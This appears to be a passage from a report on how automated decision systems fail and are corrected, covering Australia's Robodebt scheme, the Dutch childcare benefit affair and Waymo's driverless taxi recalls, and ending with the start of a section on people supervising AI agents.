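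The announced changes correct the complaint system for future users but do not require Meta to reopen complaints it rejected while users had no way to explain them. The DSA guarantees the right to complain for only six months after a decision, so many people who needed the new form may be too late to use it by the time it is due.

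## Wrongful benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia and the Netherlands reviewed very large numbers of old decisions after government agencies wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, whereas Meta does not have to reopen the complaints it rejected under its old system. Government lawyers in both countries had identified the fault years before anyone stopped it, and both countries were still putting things right in December 2026.

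Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Under it, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from approximately 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, according to Palmen (2026) in *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*.

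### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports that she has no pay. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned.

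| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$100 |

Averaging makes it look as if she received A$500 too much 13 times, so the agency demands A$6,500 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the first half of the year, but that does not offset the error because she received no benefit then.

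The method works for people with steady pay but not for those with irregular work, who are most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Australian governments had encouraged that pattern of work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* counts more than 20 amendments to social security law since 1980 meant to get recipients into part-time and casual jobs.

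Robodebt did not require advanced technology. It followed fixed rules and could not depart from them, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* explains.

### The checks that staff stopped making

A mismatch between two databases is a reasonable reason to investigate. Before Robodebt, staff examined about 20,000 such files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw that quotes the official inquiry. A caseworker who obtained the woman's payslips would have seen at once that her job ended halfway through the year.

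Passages quoted by Self-Employed Australia show that the new scheme was designed to reduce or remove this human work. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't, the agency treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so someone contacted in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job six years earlier.

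Without the manual checks, the agency could open far more cases. The Australian Government puts the number of reviews at 220,439 before 2017, about as many as the previous staff would have completed in 11 years, and at 928,751 in the later phases. Not every review produced a debt, but a false alarm that a caseworker would once have dismissed now became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

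Officials also seem to have assumed that anyone with such a debt had failed to report a change in income, a failure that could justify adding a penalty. The inquiry called that "an extraordinary assumption", since averaging could not even prove that the person owed the debt.

### Australian warnings from 2014 to 2019

The first clear warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the department passed this advice on. But the department's position did reach ministers. On 20 February 2015, the responsible minister signed a briefing which noted that the plan would need a change in the law.

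Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. According to Beach, the proposal avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely saying that the way of calculating income would not change. The inquiry concluded that the minister should have asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt itself.

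After the debts went out, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, but each ruling helped only one person, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, and the department could keep the question out of a public hearing by not appealing. The department therefore lost repeatedly without having to change its method or tell other people with the same kind of debt that they might win too.

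The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the scheme in April 2017, but it did not stop the scheme. The inquiry later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped the report. An ombudsman depends on the agency for much of the evidence, so outside supervision can fail if officials withhold the most important document.

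By then the press had covered the false debts widely, and the inquiry concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent at the beginning of 2017. About four-fifths of the reviews took place after that. The inquiry also found that the minister then in charge had used information about welfare recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism.

Legal action finally had an effect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Report* records that lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019 and that the government announced the same day that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income without other proof. Eight days later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to court orders declaring that her debt had no valid basis.

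Staff at the Allegheny hotline who complained of odd scores had trouble showing whether the tool was broken. Australia's lawyers and tribunal members could easily show that the debt scheme's method was wrong, because anyone could test it with a calculator and the statute. The people who could end the scheme had promised savings from it and had little to lose while it continued. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had power and enough knowledge, or easy access to it, but lacked fitting intentions.

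### Refunds and two Australian settlements

The government corrected the debts quickly once it had decided to, and the first stage of redress followed within months. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel what remained unpaid. Its records showed which debts relied on averaging and how much each person had paid, so hundreds of thousands of people did not have to prove that they had been wronged.

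Cases needed more work if the agency had later recalculated the debt from real pay records. The person might owe less than the agency had collected, or at least as much. The later settlement treats these two groups differently because people in the second group had not overpaid, even though the original demand was unlawful.

Refunds did not compensate people for lost interest, missed rent or years of worry. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved an A$112 million settlement for a class of 648,000 people. The judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

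A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It had obtained thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used these documents to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. In 2021, the claimants had settled for less than a quarter of that amount, partly because they could not see the evidence against the government.

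Under the new settlement, people choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. Anyone who overpaid because of an averaged debt can receive A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show some loss. People who choose an assessment can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, as well as compensation for financial losses and aggravated damages, which have no cap. Relatives who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to someone's death can also claim.

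Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm running the scheme expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. By then, the earliest victims will have waited about 13 years.

The firm may spend up to A$60 million on administration, which the government pays separately. Its estimate is A$56.9 million, or roughly A$455 for each of the 125,000 or so people who SBS reports had registered. The company that financed the appeal gets A$35 million out of the compensation. It had asked for A$71.25 million and has gone to the appeals court, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

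### What the Dutch risk model did

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the difference afterwards. Mistakes are common because jobs and childcare arrangements change during the year.

From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to select applications for checking, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

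Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed a high-scoring family received no explanation for the score. They could not tell whether it reflected an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality, so they could not reject a score that was high for a bad reason and could only search the file for something wrong.

Hotline staff in Allegheny did not get reasons for their scores either, but they had heard the caller and formed their own view of the family. A Dutch reviewer started from a suspicion raised by software. If the reviewer looked hard enough, a missing signature or receipt might seem to confirm it, even though families with low scores could have the same gaps in their paperwork.

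### The repayment rule and the manual fraud hunts

The model affected whom staff checked, but the repayment rule determined how much a family could lose. If parents could not prove they had paid their whole share of the childcare bill, the authority held that they had no right to any benefit for that year.

In a simplified example, childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €11,000 and the parents must pay the other €1,000, but they can prove that they paid only €800. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €183, to match the €11,800 of proven costs. Under the authority's rule, they would have had to repay all €11,000. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

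Staff also selected many families without the model. After a scandal over benefit fraud by organised groups, the authority set up a team in 2013 to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries. When the team suspected an agency, officials treated the parents who used it as suspects too, and could stop benefits for all of them and demand many documents from each family.

Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence. They could then refuse an affordable repayment plan, which turned a disputed debt into a financial crisis.

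The total harm cannot be reliably divided between the model, the law and the manual investigations. Compensation covers benefit years from 2005, but the model came into use in 2013, so it cannot explain the earliest cases. The team's group investigations did not depend on it either. Where the model selected a family, the harm from its selection is hard to separate from the harm from the repayment rule, because a check led to ruin mainly when the rule turned a small gap into a large debt. Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks less discriminatory, but the repayment rule would still have applied to every family that staff checked.

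### Dutch warnings and inquiries

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the benefits department, advised in March 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards parents who used one childcare agency and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside, and the public learned of it only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation programme.

The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017. In a report on 232 families, he described the authority's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The government began compensating them only after an outside committee criticised the authority's bias against them in November 2019.

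Dutch courts were a weaker check than Australian ones. Parents who appealed often lost, because judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule. Until October 2019, a family's lawyer could show that the result was absurd but not that it was illegal. Journalists, two members of parliament and the parents kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

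Promises to learn from such inquiries are hard to enforce. A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy more broadly and reported in 2024. A minister promised yearly reports on its recommendations. Parliament never received one, partly because the cabinet fell in June 2025, according to an official note on 1848.nl, a site that publishes parliamentary documents. Australia's government accepted all 56 of its Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

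### Assessing 69,577 applications

The Dutch state could not simply repay every debt, because some parents had received too much. Repayment depended on whether the authority had treated a family unfairly, which its databases did not record. So the government invited parents to apply and assessed them individually.

Parents who passed an initial quick check received €30,000, a flat sum that ministers had chosen in December 2020 to provide help fast. In the detailed assessment that followed, a personal case handler examined each year's records and listened to the parent's account. The compensation includes 25% of the amount at stake and €500 for every half-year of trouble, counted until the date of the decision. Each year of delay therefore costs the state another €1,000 per family. If the total is less than €30,000, the parent still receives €30,000.

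By 31 December 2025, 69,577 people had applied and 99.5% had received the outcome of their assessment. Recognised parents had been awarded €40,418 on average. About 61% got no more than the €30,000 minimum, and 1,864 got more than €90,000.

According to Palmen's figures, 31,325 parents had applied by April 2021, and the last would have waited until autumn 2023 even if staff had dealt with them strictly in order.

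The quick check missed about 14,740 parents, a third of the final total, who were recognised as victims only after the full assessment. The newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported in June 2026 that the ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If so, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify, and the state paid them at least €600 million. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for real victims. The state will not ask for the money back.

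NRC's figure is an estimate from insiders, not an audit, and the Ministerie van Financiën's July 2026 letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), refers only to "possible" overcompensation. Still, the organisation created to repair the damage from ignored warnings seems to have ignored some warnings itself.

The government's written answers to MPs, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), put the cost of the programme at €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Only €1.7 billion of that was compensation from the quick checks and detailed assessments. The rest included administration, paying off debts, compensation for children and former partners, and funding for help from local councils.

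Staff numbers give a better idea of the administrative effort. The main agency grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then shrank to 1,562 a year later. That adds up to about 8,000 years of full-time work, or six weeks for each applicant. At an illustrative €100,000 a year per post, including overheads, the staff alone would have cost about €800 million.

Parents challenged many of the results. At the end of 2025, 8,703 formal objections were open. The agency had accepted, at least in part, 37% of the objections it had ruled on. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to make an overdue decision by a fixed date, and it had missed nearly four in five of those deadlines.

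### Claims for further damage

Parents whose losses were greater than the standard compensation can claim the difference. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had finished. There are two main ways to claim, and both use the same principles for calculating damage. Parents can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out the loss, or they can list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website, where they can expect an offer after about a month.

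The ministry had hoped that the faster route would be popular, but four in five chose SGH. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675 for the government to have a chance of making every offer by the end of 2027. Those figures imply roughly 10,000 remaining cases, which would take until mid-2029 at the September pace. Moinat (2026), an MP citing a newspaper report, said in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH began work on their claim.

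The table sets the two countries' main figures side by side.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | 43,753 recognised out of 69,577 applicants |
| How the state found them | Debt records for refunds, registration for the new settlement | Parents had to apply |
| Compensation | A$112 million paid in 2022, A$475 million more agreed | €1.7 billion in standard compensation by end of 2025 |
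| Standard payment | A$1,000 or A$1,750 | At least €30,000 |
| Administration | Up to A$60 million for the new settlement | About 8,000 staff-years at the main agency |
| Waiting time | Fixed sums due by March 2027, individual claims in 2028 | Standard assessments finished in 2025, further damage due by end of 2027 but at risk |
| Open cases | About 125,000 registered claims in June 2026 | 8,703 objections in December 2025, about 15,700 damage claims in March 2026 |

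Most of the Australian compensation is in addition to refunds worth A$751 million. The Dutch scheme covers many more kinds of harm, including debts to third parties, so Australia's lower cost per person does not by itself mean its scheme is more efficient.

### Flat payments or individual assessment

Suppose a faulty system has harmed 100,000 people. Of these, 90,000 lost A$1,500 each and 10,000 lost A$30,000 each, a total of A$435 million. If the government divides that sum equally, everyone gets A$4,350. Most people then receive nearly three times their loss, while those who lost the most get about 15% of theirs. Assessing each person's loss would be more accurate, but at A$5,000 per case it would cost A$500 million, more than the total losses.

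The Australian settlement tries to avoid both problems by letting people choose whether to have an assessment. If only the 10,000 people with serious losses ask for one, the assessments cost A$50 million and the others get their money sooner. Beach approved the design for this reason, noting that people's circumstances varied too much for a single formula but that it made no sense to investigate every small claim.

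The choice works only if people with serious losses take the slower route and can prove their case. Some will have lost the documents or be too unwell to go through it again, and may accept A$1,750 for a loss of many thousands. One objector told the court that victims had to prove harm from a time when they were least able to seek help. The Netherlands has had the opposite problem, because most parents preferred the more personal route, which became overloaded. If 80% of the 100,000 people in the example chose assessment, it would cost A$400 million.

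Parents whom the state treated as fraudsters may want someone to listen, explain and apologise, as well as pay them. Those who rated the detailed Dutch assessment gave it 7.1 out of 10 on average, and 71% gave it at least 7. But its thoroughness kept other parents waiting for years, and a case handler can make a first payment before apologising.

The Dutch flat payment of €30,000 was large enough to get a family out of debt, but it also made every wrongly accepted claim expensive and gave people with weak claims a strong reason to apply. With Australia's A$1,750 payment, an occasional mistake costs little, but the sum does not come close to compensating someone who lost a home. A large flat payment needs a reliable test of who qualifies, and the Dutch quick check was not reliable.

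Where records already identify the victims, there is little reason to make them apply for a small flat sum. Robodebt's first settlement did not require registration, but the second did, and only about 34% of eligible people registered. Beach considered registration proper because the new scheme was more complex, and thought the registration rate showed neither support nor dissatisfaction. Complexity is a fair reason to require registration for the individual claims, but a less convincing one for the A$1,750 payment, since the government had to supply the data that sorted people into groups anyway. The people who missed the deadline include some who struggle with official forms, and any money left over goes back to the government.

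Payments can also create new problems with recipients' benefits. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, Australia promised to exempt the settlement money from tax, income tests and the rules that let the government recover money from compensation payouts. But recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and assets, so anyone who saves the money needs clear advice about whether it could affect a later benefit.

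For most mass errors, it would probably be best to start with an automatic refund and a modest flat payment to everyone the records identify. People with larger losses could then ask for an assessment without giving up what they had already received. Australia partly followed this order, with refunds first and individual claims years later. The Dutch government also paid a flat sum first, but it could not determine from its records whom to pay.

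Some harm does not fit either method. Social workers removed some children of the affected Dutch families from their homes, and the government had promised to re-examine all of these children's files. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that this would not happen for the time being. In November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* by the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026). Compensation may help such children as adults, but somebody has to read each file to find out whether the child should have been removed and whether a child still in care could go home.

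## Driverless taxis: remote staff, recalls and regulators

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can change the software in all its cars in about two weeks, whereas governments in Australia and the Netherlands took years to stop wrongful debts and longer to compensate people for them. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It owns the whole fleet, so it can install updates itself, while Epic had to wait for hospitals to install them. Between November 2025 and June 2026 Waymo updated its cars once to stop them passing school buses illegally and once to keep them out of freeway roadworks, but both problems continued in some cars.

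### What remote staff do

Nobody sits at the wheel during an ordinary Waymo trip, but staff elsewhere can help the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, defines this remote assistance as "information or advice" from a person at another location. The car sends a question, an agent replies, and the car keeps driving itself.

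Remote staff can give a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four of them before the Waymo car did. There was no crash.

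The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to commit a violation. In March the NTSB was still investigating the cause, and Koopman expected a final report to take one to two years (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). One possible safeguard is to ask a second agent before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, much as the AI Act requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match. The only loss would be a little time, since the car can safely wait behind a bus.

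Remote staff can do much less in an emergency. Also in January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. Someone answering the car's questions from another state could not have prevented the collision. According to the NTSB, an agent called 911 afterwards and directed the car to the kerb.

Assistance also tends to depend on the car detecting that it needs help. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open may not request it. At 65 mph, the car would travel more than half a mile in the 30 seconds an agent might need to understand the scene.

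Waymo's recall reports on school buses and roadworks don't state how many agents it employs or how many cars each one serves. A simple ratio of cars to agents would reveal little anyway. Suppose 4,000 cars are on the road, each needs help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That keeps about 17 agents busy on average, or one for every 240 cars. If 500 cars then need help at the same time, those 17 agents take about 15 minutes to respond to them all. Responding to all 500 within a minute would take 250 agents. A regulator would therefore need to know how long cars wait at the busiest moments, and how often agents give wrong answers then.

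### How the company and regulators learn of a fault

Waymo monitors its cars in use and receives traffic citations and complaints. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo notified the agency on 23 January, and the agency opened an investigation just five days later based on a required report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

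A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger a required report. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car in Georgia had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the bus's stop arm.

School districts provided the most systematic evidence. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. New York's job applicants have no similar way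 to see when software has ranked them unfairly.

Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand far more information than an outsider could collect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus. It also requested video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds beforehand, along with all internal tests, the rules for deciding when a car may proceed, and recordings of any remote assistance. It did not ask for the number of remote agents. A company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

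### The school bus recall

Waymo explained the fault in the report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

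Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo tested the correction and began installing it in stages on 5 November. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known violation.

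Installing updates in stages means some cars get them later, but it is a sensible precaution. The August release made an improvement for one purpose but created a fault throughout the fleet, and a hurried correction could do the same.

When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle in the United States, it formally acknowledges a safety defect, which it must report to NHTSA and fix. Owners of ordinary cars get a letter and may have to visit a dealer. In a software recall, the cars can stay on the road and receive an update. Waymo had no owners to notify, and it finished installing the fix 23 days before filing the report on 10 December.

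A manufacturer can install a correction without first getting NHTSA's approval. It tests the correction itself and declares the update complete. If the problem continues, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the correction was good enough.

Austin's schools did not want to rely on the update alone, so they asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked the company whether it would agree. Waymo declined because it believed the software was already safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

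### Violations after the update

The school district soon had reason to doubt that the correction had worked. CBT News reports that the district recorded five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November cars may not yet have had the update, but the 1 December car must have had it. More violations followed on 12 and 14 January. On 25 March a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

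On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. The agency had continued its original investigation and found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and it will use the query to examine why. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but that period includes the summer holidays.

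An update may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. Suppose a fleet commits 18 violations in the nine weeks before an update and 27 in the next 27 weeks of school. Then 60% of the violations come after the update, even though the weekly rate has halved. If the fleet has also doubled and each car meets as many buses as before, the rate per encounter has fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA's question about how often each car met a stopped bus is useful because regulators need the answer to calculate this rate.

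Even if violations fell sharply, the cause of the remaining ones would still be in question. The agent's wrong answer in January was a different fault from the one Waymo had corrected. A company that counted only violations with the original cause could declare success while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

A fleet owner could check whether a correction worked in much less than a year. Suppose a fault makes cars pass one stopped bus in every 1,000. If an update has no effect, there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 encounters will contain no violation, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the update worked. The chance of 3,000 clean encounters is only 5%, and a fleet of about 3,000 cars could reach that number with an average of one encounter each. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean encounters, which is feasible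 during a school term. But someone has to review the encounters without relying on the software to identify every bus, because its records would omit any bus it failed to recognise.

### Freeway roadworks and the November recalls

The roadworks fault followed a similar course in 2026. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled such closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. They had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

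The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later announced a recall. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last ones received the update. According to Sataua, passenger rides gradually returned in late July.

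Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, in San Francisco, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, before police blocked it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

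On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating cars without drivers on freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas where construction crews were working. The DMV did not publicise the order until 17 November, as Paoletto notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). By then Waymo was pausing freeway rides in every area that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

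Waymo then filed two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem by the end of November, so it was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

| Recall | Fault | Waymo's response | What happened next |
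|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 | Further violations, and a recall query a year later |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | Tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure | Waymo suspended service in four cities later that month |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Updated every affected car by 29 June | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
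| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips | Permanent fix still in development |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Updated the software before filing the recall | Too early to tell |

An operating restriction can protect people before engineers understand a fault, but it has to cover the right conditions. All affected Waymo cars had the interim flood measures by 20 April. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo still suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Keeping cars off freeways is a cruder restriction, but it is much easier to enforce than a rule that depends on recognising a flood.

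### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers. It calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

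Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found that its taxis crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study's results aren't directly comparable with Waymo's analysis of injuries.

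Neither figure measures how often cars pass school buses or enter roadworks, because those incidents caused no crashes. Even if they had, a rare fault could have little effect on the total. If a roadworks fault caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles, there would be 27 more over 270 million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 79%. The danger to construction crews could still be considerable.

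The total also includes miles driven as the software and driving conditions changed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles recorded by earlier versions of the software. California passengers could not take freeway trips until November 2025, so the total may include relatively few freeway miles.

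Shared software also makes rare faults more dangerous because many cars can repeat the same mistake. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered a closed lane, as a single careless human driver might. A larger fleet would meet such conditions more often, and Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

Still, the crash figures are a good reason to keep restrictions narrow. A ban on all Waymo trips might cause more injuries than it prevented if passengers switched to cars with human drivers. California barred driverless trips only on freeways, and the Austin schools' request covered only particular hours of the day.

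### Why California could act within days

California acted six days after the incident near Burlingame, although problems in May had given it a long warning. Required crash reports played little part, because nobody had crashed. It helped more that anyone, including a driver with a phone, can see when a car is in the wrong lane. Investigators didn't need to infer the fault from thousands of decisions or wait years to learn whether each one had been correct.

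Waymo alone was also responsible for the cars, the software and the remote staff, so it could not pass the problem to another company. It could apply both a software update and a restriction to the entire fleet. By contrast, when a hospital's sepsis model misses a patient, the hospital may blame the vendor's design and the vendor may blame how staff used the model.

The most important difference is the DMV's power over Waymo's permit. NHTSA's recall process let the cars keep driving past school buses while investigators assessed the remedy. On freeways, California restricted the cars first. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem effectively, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo loses business while the restriction lasts, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence quickly.

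Other California rules adopted in 2026 allow faster intervention on the road. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that disobeys may have its permit restricted or suspended. Such an order could keep cars away from an unexpected closure if officials send it before the cars arrive.

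The DMV still has to decide what counts as an effective correction. Waymo's specialists can take over from a car that misreads a closure, but a small test fleet may come across few closures by chance. Waymo could stage more on a private track, with missing cones, unusual signs or police directing traffic by hand. It could then check on supervised freeway trips whether the cars behave the same way in real traffic.

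## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from its user, works out how to reach it and carries out the steps itself. A language model chooses the steps and uses connected tools to search the web, edit files, run programs or send messages. If a manager asks an agent to correct a sales report, for example, it might open the accounts, write and run a program that recalculates the totals, change a database and email the result to colleagues. An agent's mistakes are harder to spot than a driverless taxi in a closed freeway lane, because each may be a single step among hundreds on a computer.

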